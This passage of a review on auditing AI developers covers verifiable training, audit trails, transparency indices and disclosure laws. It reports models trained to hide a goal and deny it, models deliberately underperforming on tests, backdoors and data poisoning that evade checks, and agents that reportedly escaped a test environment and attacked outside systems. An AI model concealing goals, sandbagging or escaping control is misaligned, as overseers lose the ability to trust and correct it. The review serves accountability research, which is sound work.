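where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give the figures for a run of 200 steps in the table below. The last two rows apply the same formula to a hypothetical run of a million steps.

| Steps in the run | False steps | Steps checked | Chance of choosing a false step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 10 | 5% |
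| 200 | 5 | 10 | 23% |
| 200 | 10 | 10 | 41% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 300 | 95% |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 300 | 0.03% |

Random checks therefore deter large-scale cheating well but do little to deter a single false step. Even a small addition to the training data can matter a great deal. Souly and colleagues found in 2025 that about 250 poisoned documents, a tiny fraction of the data in a large training run, could plant a simple backdoor in language models of several sizes.

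Another difficulty is that an honest checker who repeats an honest developer's run can end up with a slightly different model, as *OVIG* (2026) notes. Computers round their results, and different chips add the same numbers in different orders, so their rounding errors differ. Auditors must therefore tolerate small differences to avoid accusing honest developers, but this gives dishonest developers room to hide small changes.

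The developers of Open-1B, a small language model released in September 2026, solved this problem by making every calculation give identical results on different machines. *OPEN-1B* (2026) reports that they published all the pretraining data and code, along with checkpoints every 100 steps, and that anyone can repeat any step of that training on an ordinary computer. This method made the most important calculations run several times slower than usual. Partly for this reason, the team used about a tenth as much data as the makers of a comparable model, and Open-1B does worse than that model on standard tests.

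Xia and colleagues accept a narrower guarantee, which requires the auditor to use the same type of hardware and software as the developer. In their test, a company secretly cheated while fine-tuning (further training) a customer's 7-billion-parameter model for 100 steps. The company misreported the model's error at step 19, misreported the size of an update at step 35 and skipped an update at step 51. After the company had sealed its records, the auditor's software chose ten steps at random. It accepted the first seven and then rejected step 35, where the company had reported an update of zero but repeating the calculation gave about 0.085. Training took 363 seconds and the audit took about 145, though the audit would take less time relative to training in a longer run with the same number of checks. Making the calculations repeatable slowed the training of models this size by 13 to 50 per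 cent.

Xia and colleagues also tried checking steps that looked unusual in the company's records. This cut the audit time by 49 and 67 per cent in two tests where the company had raised the learning rate, a setting that controls the size of each adjustment. When the company had skipped updates instead, the records looked normal and the audit took 38 per cent longer than a purely random one. The researchers used their knowledge of the cheating to decide how many steps to check, which a real auditor could not do.

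*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) comes closest to filling the gap that Choi and colleagues left. Its software records a compact fingerprint of the model at every update and repeats a random 1 per cent of the updates during training. On models of up to 2 billion parameters, this added at most 19 per cent to training time and 11 per cent to memory use. The software detected added, removed and substituted data almost every time once the amount was large enough to poison a model, at least when the changes were spread evenly through the run. But part of it runs on the developer's own computers, and Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot tamper with that part or imitate it. A frontier developer with a large security staff might be able to, though an academic team under pressure to publish probably couldn't.

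When a developer and an auditor disagree about a training run, they may need a way to settle who is right without much computation. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), the auditor repeats the whole run, and if the results differ, the two sides search for the first step where they diverged. A judge with little computing power then examines that step and can penalise either the developer for false training or the auditor for a false alarm. *Verde* (2025) describes a similar search. If each side saves 100 checkpoints, then 100 more within the disputed segment, and so on, it repeats less than 1.1 per cent of the training but needs a few terabytes of storage. These procedures would give a court unusually precise evidence, but someone must first pay for a second full training run, which few auditors of a frontier model could afford.

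### Proofs that keep the training secret

All these checks require the developer to show somebody its data and its model. Zero-knowledge proofs could in principle avoid this by letting a developer prove that it carried out every training step correctly on the data it had sealed, but the proofs take a long time to produce. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports that a 2024 system called Kaizen takes about 15 minutes to prove one training step for an image-recognition network with 10 million parameters. At that speed, proving the 18,000 steps in the GPT-2 experiment would take six months, and the GPT-2 model was twelve times larger than the image-recognition network.

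Proving only a small amount of extra training takes much less computation. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports that proving each step takes 17 to 31 seconds when the developer trains a small add-on and leaves the rest of the model unchanged. A laptop can check the proof of one step in about 8 milliseconds. A hospital that pays a company to adapt a model to its own notes might find this affordable, but the proof would not show a regulator how the original model was made.

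Liang and colleagues reduced the computation needed by leaving training out of the proof. In their method, the auditor first decides what to measure, then chooses the test texts only after the developer has committed to a finished model. This prevents the developer from replacing the model with a safer one or training it on the test texts in advance. The developer then proves what score the committed model gets on those texts. Producing the proof takes 41 to 59 seconds for models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters and 131 seconds for one of 13 billion, though these totals come from timing the main calculations separately. A regulator could use such a proof to check a developer's claims about how its model handles medical questions without seeing the model.

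However, this is a model audit, even though it is called a proof of training. It would not show which data the developer used or whether staff ignored a warning. The regulator would also need to know that customers were getting the sealed model. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes another type of proof that could help with this by showing that a particular answer came from a particular sealed model.

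### Logs of approvals and exceptions

Proofs and repeated training can check calculations, but a forum often wants to know who made a decision and why. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes keeping both kinds of information in one chronological log. Software would automatically record training runs, test results, releases and changes to settings. Staff would add entries when they approved a release, allowed an exception to a safeguard or vouched for something such as a data licence. Each of these entries would name the person responsible and give their reasons.

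One example is a bank whose chatbot recommends a mortgage that the bank's underwriters later judge unsuitable for the customer. At many companies, investigators would have to search through emails, settings files and several software tools to find out which version of the chatbot the customer had used. With an audit trail, they could look up the version, its instructions on the day of the recommendation, and who had approved it and for which customers.

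The log makes tampering evident by linking its entries. Each entry contains a code calculated from its own contents and the previous entry's code, so if someone edits an old entry, the codes no longer match. If the company holds the only copy, it could still change an entry and recalculate every later code, or delete the most recent entries, without being detected. To catch this, an outsider needs to hold a recent code for comparison. Ojewale and colleagues suggest optional outside timestamping services, but their free demonstration software uses only the linked codes.

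*Auditability Is Not One Property* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning, points out that even if a log is intact and a computer can reproduce every event in it, this does not prove that the training procedure named in the log produced it. Ojewale and colleagues acknowledge that their trail shows the order of events but not which events caused others. They have not tested whether investigators reach better conclusions with a trail than without one.

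### What each kind of access can show

Suppose an auditor has confirmed that every record is true. The auditor may still not know how the model behaves. Cen, Fabrizio and colleagues, in *Auditing AI*, compare four things that a developer could let an auditor see:

- **The training data** can show whether the developer cleaned it and represented different groups fairly. But the same data can produce both a hiring system that discriminates and one that does not.
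- **The training procedure** can reveal what the developer was trying to achieve and where it made mistakes. It is also the most likely to expose trade secrets.
- **The untrained model** shows the system's structure, including what goes in and what comes out. When Twitter published its recommendation algorithm, readers learned that half of the posts shown to a user came from accounts the user did not follow.
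- **The trained model** is the only one of the four that lets an auditor test how the system actually behaves.

Cen and colleagues conclude that access to the trained model is most useful, ideally with carefully chosen access to the rest. They believe asking the model questions and reading its answers, which researchers call black-box access, is often more than enough. They compare it to crash-testing a car without taking it apart.

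Kroll and colleagues disagree, describing black-box testing as the least powerful way to understand software because the tester may not be able to tell why an output changed or whether the change matters. Both views could be right for different faults. An auditor can find out whether a hiring system rejects more women by submitting enough applications, but a fault that rarely appears, or that the model conceals, is much harder to find this way.

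### Searching for a hidden objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested the value of access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to pursue a secret goal and then asked teams of researchers to find it.

Marks and colleagues trained a model to seek high scores from the automatic grader that developers use to rate a model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents describing 52 invented biases of such graders, such as scoring recipes higher when they contain chocolate, and then rewarded it for exploiting most of these biases. The model also exploited biases that appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had learned a general goal rather than a list of habits. They also trained it not to admit this goal when asked.

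Three of the four teams had the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. They searched the data, tried to trick the model into revealing the goal, and used interpretability tools, which try to identify the concepts a model is using internally. The fourth team could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and did not find the goal.

This is good evidence that outsiders with ordinary access can miss something that better-equipped auditors find. It is weaker evidence about which kind of access matters, because there were only four teams and the losing team lacked both the training data and the model's internals. The training data was also unusually helpful because it contained documents describing the biases the model exploited, and real developers seldom leave such a clear explanation in their files.

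In a later study, *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (2025), Bricken, Wang and colleagues gave the same task to an AI agent, which found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of attempts. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the figure to 42 per cent. Automated audits are practical to repeat, but a single audit that finds nothing is poor evidence that a model is safe.

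Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test, *AuditBench* (2026), with 56 models that each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as secretly favouring a country. Their auditing agent did best with tools that only queried the model, even though it could also use tools that examined the model's internals. This supports Cen and colleagues more than the original game did. Models that had learned their hidden behaviour from documents were also easier to audit than those that had learned it from examples of it, so the original game may have been an easy case.

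The UK's AI Security Institute studied a harder problem: models that deliberately do badly on tests to hide what they can do. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise in which one team prepared five models, some of which underperformed on purpose, and another team tried to identify them. The auditors could not do so reliably, whether they questioned the models or examined their internals. A little further training on a correct answer restored the underperforming models' full performance. But it sometimes also improved the models that were not underperforming on purpose, so an auditor who relied on it could wrongly accuse a developer.

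### Traits that the training data does not reveal

Reading the training data helped the winning teams because the important documents were in it. But Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can pick up a trait from data that contains no visible sign of it. They instructed a model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that was not a plain sequence of numbers, then trained a second model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 12 per cent of the time before this training and about 60 per cent of the time afterwards.

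Harmful traits spread in the same way. When the first model gave malicious answers, the researchers also removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. The second model still gave harmful answers to nearly 10 per cent of neutral questions, up from none before the training. The effect largely disappeared when the two models had different starting points, so the numbers apparently contained a pattern that only a closely related model could learn.

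An auditor could read every sequence in that dataset, repeat the training to confirm that the developer had used no other data, and still not notice a problem. A useful record would state which model had generated the numbers. Developers often train new models on the output of older ones, so a record of where data came from may matter more than a careful description of its contents. An auditor who knew the source model could check it for faults and test the new model for the same ones.

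Training data can also have effects far beyond its subject. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. The model then gave disturbing answers to questions unrelated to code, including dangerous advice and claims that AI should enslave humans. It did this about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model almost never did.

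The researchers repeated the experiment with the same flawed code, but changed the requests so that the user wanted the code for teaching a computer security class. The model trained on this version did not give the disturbing answers. A datasheet that described both datasets as "insecure code" would have been accurate, but it would have omitted the difference in the requests that changed the model's behavior.

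A process auditor in early 2025 might have objected to the flawed code but would have had little reason to predict the rest. A model auditor would probably have noticed it by asking a few general questions. Now that the study has been published, a developer that fine-tunes a model on harmful examples and tests only the skill being taught has a much weaker excuse. Selbst and Barocas expected the standard of care to develop this way.

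Betley and colleagues also trained a version that gave the disturbing answers only when the question contained a trigger phrase. Without the phrase it seemed normal, so the general questions that revealed the problem in the first model would not have revealed it in this one. A process auditor would have the advantage here, because the phrase appeared repeatedly in the training data.

### Which audit catches which fault

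These experiments suggest that process audits and model audits miss different things:

| Fault | Process audit | Model audit |
|---|---|---|
| The developer invented a test result | Likely to catch it if the auditor can see the raw results | May show that the reported score is wrong, but not who knew |
| Someone altered a report after an accident | Catches it if the developer had sealed the original | Cannot catch it |
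| The model often behaves badly on a subject that nobody tested | Shows that the test is missing | Likely to catch it |
| The model inherited a trait from another model | Shows where the data came from, if anyone recorded it | Catches it if the auditor tests for that trait |
| A secret trigger appears in the declared training data | Can catch it | Likely to miss it |
| The developer planted a trigger in a few undeclared steps | Likely to miss it | Likely to miss it |
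| The model makes a rare mistake that nobody anticipated | Likely to miss it | Likely to miss it |

For many of these faults, auditors can use the findings of one audit to decide where to look in the other. If the records show that a developer never tested its chatbot on medical questions, a model auditor can ask the chatbot those questions. If a model behaves oddly, a process auditor can search the training data for the reason and find out whether staff had seen the same behaviour. The auditors therefore need to share their findings, but a contract that gives each of them only part of the evidence could prevent this.

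The undeclared trigger is the most worrying case because it involves a dishonest developer. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a developer can hide a backdoor in some kinds of model so that no practical test of the finished model will find it. The main hope of catching it is then a record of the training, but random checks will probably miss a few false steps among a million. An employee who reports the scheme may be a better safeguard than an audit of either the model or the training record.

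An AI system can make a rare mistake even when its developer has been honest. More rigorous checks of the records for the payment agent that confused two flour suppliers would have confirmed that its developer had been careful, but would not have found the fault before the bakery did.

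## What developers disclose and how far they obey disclosure rules

Auditors can check a developer's records only if the developer shares them, and most outsiders see only what it publishes. Researchers have counted what companies disclose voluntarily and looked for documents that a law requires.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure of what developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT have published three times since 2023. A foundation model is a large general-purpose model that other products can build on. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), appeared in December 2025 and scores the flagship models of 13 companies on 100 indicators, each worth one point. For every indicator, the researchers stated what a company must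 disclose to earn the point and gave an example of an adequate answer.

Thirty-four of the indicators concern the resources used to build a model, such as the main sources of training data and the pay of the people who labelled the data. Thirty concern the model and its release, including whether the developer tested it for risks beforehand and whether outsiders could repeat those tests. The other 36 cover what happens after release, such as who uses the model and how the company reports misuse.

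For Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025), researchers asked companies to submit reports on themselves and discussed the scores with them. Seven companies submitted reports, including Google, OpenAI and Meta. The researchers compiled reports for the other six, among them Anthropic, DeepSeek and xAI, from public documents.

Scores ranged from 95 for IBM to 14 for xAI and Midjourney. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged 36. According to Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), IBM was the only company to describe its training data in enough detail for outsiders to replicate it, and the only one to let outside parties such as auditors see the data. A commercial developer can therefore disclose far more than most do. But IBM sells mainly to other businesses, which may demand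 such information before they buy, and it has less to lose from revealing its methods than a company with one of the leading models.

Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used in training, how people use their models and how the models affect society. Ten of the 13 companies published nothing about their energy use, carbon emissions or water use. Six, including Google and OpenAI, earned no points for information about the model itself, such as its size and structure.

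Most companies published many test results, but Wan and colleagues found that none adequately disclosed how far the test questions overlapped with the training data. For anyone judging a developer's care, this is the most serious omission, because a model that has already seen the questions may score well by remembering the answers. A regulator who relied on the published score could then conclude that the developer had good evidence of safety when it had very little.

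### Why the average score fell

The average rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to just under 41 in 2025. The researchers changed their method each time:

| Edition | Companies | Where the information came from | Indicators | Average | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Public documents | Original 100 | 37 | 54 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Reports from the companies | Original 100 | 58 | 85 |
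| December 2025 | 13 | Reports from seven companies, public documents for six | Revised 100 | 41 | 95 |

*The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same indicators as the first edition, but companies could now earn points by putting new information in their reports. They did this for 16.6 indicators on average, which accounts for much of the rise in scores. The companies became more transparent partly because researchers had asked them to.

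The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) added new topics and raised the standard for several existing ones, so a company that disclosed the same information in both years could have lost points.

The set of companies scored also changed. Four newcomers (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5, while several companies from the 2024 edition dropped out. The nine companies in both editions fell by an average of 6 points rather than 17, from about 55 to about 49. Even this smaller fall reflects both harder indicators and real changes in conduct. Individual scores varied widely, with Meta falling from 60 to 31 and Mistral from 55 to 18, while IBM and Writer improved.

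Changes at particular companies are better evidence of a decline in disclosure. Meta published no technical report for its Llama 4 model. Google was so late with its documents for Gemini 2.5 that British lawmakers questioned whether it had kept its public commitments. AI21 Labs, one of the highest scorers, disclosed its training compute, energy use and emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. The nine companies in both editions all wrote their own reports in 2024, but Anthropic and Mistral did not in 2025.

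These findings are a year old. The researchers scored models such as OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4, which newer models have replaced, so the scores may not describe what the same companies disclose in December 2026.

### What a point in the index establishes

A company earns a point for disclosing something whether or not the disclosure is true, so a falsified error rate would earn the same point as an accurate one. The researchers can judge whether an answer is detailed enough, but they can't check it against the company's files.

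Developers earn points for disclosing information, whether or not anyone acted on it. Two developers might find and publish the same dangerous fault, but one releases the model that afternoon and the other delays the release for three months to fix it. Both would earn the point for disclosing a risk evaluation. One indicator covers oversight mechanisms, but none awards a point for disclosing the evidence and objections that managers considered before approving a particular release. A process auditor would particularly want that information.

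The total also gives different kinds of disclosure equal weight. A company can gain three points by publishing its energy use, carbon emissions and water use, but only one by measuring the overlap between its tests and its training data. A buyer worried about safety would learn little from the total alone.

The index seems to put some pressure on companies. After the 2024 edition, the researchers reported that companies had developed internal processes for preparing their disclosures. But Wan and colleagues noticed that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored in the middle in 2025, and suggest that large companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one. This is plausible because the researchers can embarrass a company but not penalise it.

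### What outsiders could not infer about training compute

When a company withholds a figure, outsiders often try to estimate it. For training compute, meaning the number of calculations used to train a model, a common rule of thumb is

*C* ≈ 6 × *N* × *D*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens (words or fragments of words) in the training data. An outsider who guesses that a model has 400 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of data would estimate 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If the real figures were 200 billion and 20 trillion, training would have taken only 2.4 × 10²⁵, a fifth of the estimate. Developers often keep both numbers secret.

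On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that outsiders had typically overestimated the compute used to train its models. Kaplan wrote that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He attributed this to rapid progress in algorithms, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). Outsiders could test what the models did, but could not work out from those tests how much compute had gone into training them.

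The error matters legally because California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. If most of the year's Claude models were below that threshold, the law did not require Anthropic to publish a transparency report for each of them, though a developer can choose to publish one. People who relied on outside estimates could have accused Anthropic of breaking a rule that did not apply.

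According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (凤凰网, 2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the company had recommended since June that the threshold be lowered to 10²⁵ FLOPs. McCandlish thought the lower threshold might affect Anthropic more than most developers, and acknowledged that revealing the figures put the company at a competitive disadvantage. Both points make the statement more credible, although it also advertises Anthropic's efficiency. No outside auditor has published a check of the figures.

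Anthropic had already begun to publish other information that the index found scarce. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how much of the company's research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents and how it divides its computing power. In November, OpenAI published a long record of its models' pretraining loss, which measures how well they predict text. These disclosures suggest that some frontier developers became more open in 2026 about the pace of their work, but the companies chose what to measure and when to publish.

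### New York City's law on hiring tools

Legislators can make disclosure mandatory, but someone still has to determine which companies the requirement applies to. New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which covers automated hiring tools, since July 2023, so researchers have had longer to study compliance with it than with the newer laws on frontier developers. Its duties fall on the employers that deploy the tools rather than on the firms that develop them.

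An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor check it for bias each year, post a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city. The auditor compares how often the tool selects people of each sex and ethnic group. If it selects 30 per cent of women and 40 per cent of men, the impact ratio for women is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can comply by publishing a poor result, though rejected candidates might use that result in a discrimination lawsuit.

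In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues reported that 155 student investigators, searching as a job applicant might, found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates across 391 employers. Fewer than one employer in twenty had posted an audit, which at first suggests widespread noncompliance.

However, an employer with no audit on its website might not use an automated tool, or it may use one but have decided that the law does not apply. The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and the city's rules define this narrowly, so an employer can argue that its recruiters make the real decisions. Employers can also notify candidates by email or in a job advertisement, where the students might not have seen the notice. Wright and colleagues call the result "null compliance", because an investigator cannot tell whether a missing audit or notice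 is lawful.

The compliance rate depends on how many of the 391 employers used covered tools. If half did, about 196 owed an audit, and the 18 reports would mean that 9 per cent complied. If only one in twenty did, about 20 owed an audit, and the compliance rate would be around 92 per cent. The students' findings are consistent with either figure. To determine the actual rate, the city would need to know which employers used which tools, but the law does not provide for a register of them.

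The 18 published audits are also unlikely to be typical, because an employer whose tool treats groups unequally may risk a fine rather than publish its audit. The law allows a penalty of up to $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for later ones, and each day of unlawful use counts separately. Fines could add up over a year, but only if the city discovers the violation.

New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, published an audit of the city's enforcement in December 2025. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints and had received only two about these hiring tools in about two years. When auditors made test calls about the tools to the city's helpline, three-quarters did not reach the right department. Even with a working helpline, candidates would struggle to complain about a tool that the employer had never told them about.

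The department had also examined 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the state's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The auditors faced some of the same uncertainty as the students and did not prove that these were violations. But the difference suggests that the city's low count resulted from how it investigated as well as how employers behaved. A regulator can learn more than students can by asking employers what software they use and how recruiters treat the scores. If it doesn't ask, its figures may be no more informative than a search of public websites.

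### The first year of SB 53

California's SB 53 avoids part of this problem because it applies to a few very large companies that journalists already watch closely. Anthropic published a compliance framework in December 2025, shortly before the law took effect, and OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026. It is easy to verify that a framework exists, but there have been disputes over whether OpenAI followed what it wrote.

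The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, made its first accusation in February 2026, shortly after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the Midas Project argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its users' intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant to require those safeguards only for models that could also act autonomously for long periods. OpenAI wrote the rule, so it was well placed to know what it had intended, but it also chose the interpretation under which it had not broken the rule.

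In September, the Midas Project made a broader complaint, alleging that OpenAI had broken California's AI safety law at least three times that year (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). In its May framework, OpenAI promised to assess each new model for four dangers (hacking, help with weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control). It also promised to assign the model one of three risk tiers for each danger, with different precautions for each tier. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September without publishing a tier for any of them.

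OpenAI told Fortune that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said that its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its safety practices, and that the new document explained how those practices matched legal requirements. Assessments that OpenAI had published under the older framework rated Astra's hacking ability as "critical", the highest level.

This is a reasonable defence of the hacking assessment, because readers could still learn the level of danger even though OpenAI used a different scale. The defence is much weaker for loss of control, because the older framework, according to the Midas Project, contains no assessment of that danger, so readers could not work out the missing tier from it. OpenAI might have assigned tiers privately. Its staff could then have followed the testing procedure and still failed to publish what the law required. Investigators would need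 the dated internal assessments to tell whether this happened or OpenAI failed to do the work.

Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, pointed out that the law lets companies choose their own rules, so OpenAI might have avoided this complaint by promising less. Ziosi lists these frameworks' level of detail among the choices California must make as it implements the law.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of a closed environment and attacked Hugging Face's systems. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reported that the state did not consider the attack to have met SB 53's threshold for a reportable incident. McCandlish blamed the reliance on 10²⁶ operations for leaving the incident outside regulation. OpenAI nevertheless reported it to the EU's AI Office, and in August asked for a stronger state law, according to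 *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). A count of SB 53 reports would therefore have missed one of the year's most serious known incidents, even though OpenAI had not broken the reporting rule.

The state has since sued OpenAI. At the end of September, the California Attorney General announced a subpoena as part of a formal investigation into the attack (*As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). The lawsuit followed on 16 November (Barmann, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*, 2026). The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws rather than SB 53. The lawsuit is therefore not a ruling on the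 Midas Project's complaint, and a court has yet to decide whether the lawsuit's allegations are true.

The complaint claims that OpenAI broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control. It also states that OpenAI admitted to the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Counting OpenAI's published frameworks and safety reports would not have shown whether staff followed them or how often the safeguards failed.

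## Experiments and interviews with auditors and developers

If OpenAI broke its own policies, as California alleges, inspectors might have caught the breach, and staff who expected an inspection might not have committed it. Experimenters have tested how expecting inspection affects students, forecasters and industrial plants, but not frontier developers. Surveys and interviews of people who audit or build AI systems give some indication of how far the results apply to those developers.

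### Judging how people decide

A manager can judge employees on how they made a decision, which psychologists call process accountability, or on how it turned out, which they call outcome accountability. The case for judging developers by their records relies mainly on process accountability.

In *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability* (1999), the psychologists Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock reviewed the experiments on both kinds. They concluded that having to explain a judgement makes people think harder and more self-critically only if they know before forming an opinion that they will have to explain it, and don't know what their audience thinks. The audience should also be well informed, have a legitimate reason for asking, and care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgement.

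In a 1992 experiment, Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw studied people's tendency to put more money into a failing project because they chose it. Business students picked one of two products for extra marketing money, read that it had done badly, and then divided a further budget between the two. Students who expected to explain their reasoning put less into the failing product than students who expected to answer for the results. A developer that has spent months training a model faces a similar temptation when the safety tests go badly.

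The other conditions matter as much. In 1989 Tetlock, Linda Skitka and Richard Boettger asked people for their thoughts on political controversies. Participants who knew the views of the person they would answer to moved towards those views, while those who did not know thought about the issue in more complex ways. Participants who had already stated a position before learning they would have to justify it mostly gave arguments for it. In 2017 Tetlock told Government Executive, an American magazine for public officials, that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. He called the helpful kind "predecisional accountability to an unknown audience".

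A process audit can easily fail in two ways. If the auditor works from a published checklist, staff know what the auditor wants and can supply it without thinking about the danger the checklist was meant to address. If the auditor arrives after release, staff already have a decision to defend. The internal audit that Raji and colleagues designed avoids the second problem by starting before launch, except when staff write missing documents retrospectively.

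Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect their criteria against gaming and to choose their own measures instead of validating the ones a company prefers. But keeping the whole standard secret would be unfair to developers, who need to know what the law expects of them. An auditor could publish the standard and keep the test questions private, as examiners do.

### Ten months of forecasting

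Laboratory experiments of this kind are usually short, so they cannot show what happens once people get used to being inspected. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang and colleagues (2017) studied more than a thousand forecasters over a ten-month tournament. They randomly assigned each forecaster to be held accountable for how well they reasoned, how accurate their forecasts were, both, or neither.

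Forecasters in every accountable group did better than those who weren't held accountable. Those held accountable for accuracy also did better than those held accountable for their reasoning, and the gap grew over time. This weakens the case for governing developers through procedure alone. A plausible explanation is that forecasters held accountable for results could drop a method that wasn't working, while those held accountable for their reasoning had reason to keep following the guidelines.

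Process accountability, in which forecasters answered for their reasoning, instead helped them share knowledge more effectively, and people who read their work made more accurate forecasts as a result. Forecasters who answered for both reasoning and results were more accurate than those who answered for reasoning alone, and shared knowledge better than those who answered for results alone. Regulators may value this sharing more than the forecasters' employers would, because a developer's written explanation of why its test failed can help its competitors.

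Earlier research had mostly favoured process accountability. In *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014) review that research and criticise what it overlooks, particularly the relationships within which people give accounts. For example, an engineer may be candid with an auditor she trusts but say very little to one she thinks is collecting evidence for a lawsuit.

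The tournament's results apply best where outcomes arrive quickly. Forecasters learned within months whether they had been right, but a regulator cannot wait for a catastrophe to learn whether a developer's precautions were adequate. For ordinary harms, however, a developer could answer for both its precautions and the outcomes. In the earlier payment-agent example, the chief executive estimated that one customer in 20,000 would suffer a serious error each year. If that estimate is right and errors occur independently, two or more customers would suffer one in about 26 per cent of years, so two errors would be weak evidence against the estimate. Five or more would suffer one in only about 0.4 per cent of years. An auditor who counted five could reasonably conclude that the estimate was wrong and ask how the staff had arrived at it.

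### Changing who pays the auditor

The best evidence that auditing arrangements change conduct comes from factories. The Indian state of Gujarat required certain polluting plants to have private auditors measure their emissions, and each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment that tested what would happen if plants neither chose nor paid their auditors.

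Their sample contained 473 plants in Ahmedabad and Surat, according to 3ie, an organisation that promotes impact evaluation. For 233 of these, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated a random selection of the auditors' measurements. In the second year, auditors in this group also earned a bonus for accuracy. The other plants continued to hire their own auditors.

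Under the old system, auditors tended to report emissions just below the legal limit. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Auditors under the new system, which paid them for honest reports, were about 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. In response, the plants cut their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, a modest reduction relative to the variation between plants.

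The same incentives could affect an AI auditor. Suppose a developer pays an auditor £1 million a year and is likely to rehire it for another five years, but a critical report would raise the chance of losing the contract by 40 percentage points. A critical report would therefore cost the auditor an expected £2 million. If a false report had a 5 per cent chance of exposure, an auditor that cared only about money would report honestly only if exposure would cost it more than £40 million, since 5 per cent of £40 million is £2 million. If an independent body rechecked a quarter of all reports and always detected false ones, that threshold would fall to £8 million. If the developer had no say in who audited it, the auditor would lose no money by reporting honestly, so a small penalty would be enough.

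Applying the trial to AI calls for caution. The researchers introduced random assignment, a new source of payment and repeated measurements together, so the main comparison cannot show how much each contributed to the improvement. False reporting was also normal in the system before the trial, and nobody has shown that AI auditors falsify results on that scale. An AI auditor who wanted to please a client could instead agree to a narrow scope and report truthfully within it.

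A bigger difference is that auditors in Gujarat could measure what they were auditing. An auditor compared a chimney reading with a legal limit, and a second auditor could repeat the reading. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that the science is not yet ready for the audits of AI developers that people are discussing, because companies do not make standardised claims about the risk of losing control of AI and researchers have no settled way to measure it. Paying auditors a bonus for accuracy requires someone to know the right answer. It would work for checking whether a developer ran a promised test, and perhaps for counting a model's wrong answers about medicines, but not for estimating whether a model would one day resist its developer.

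### What auditors and engineers report

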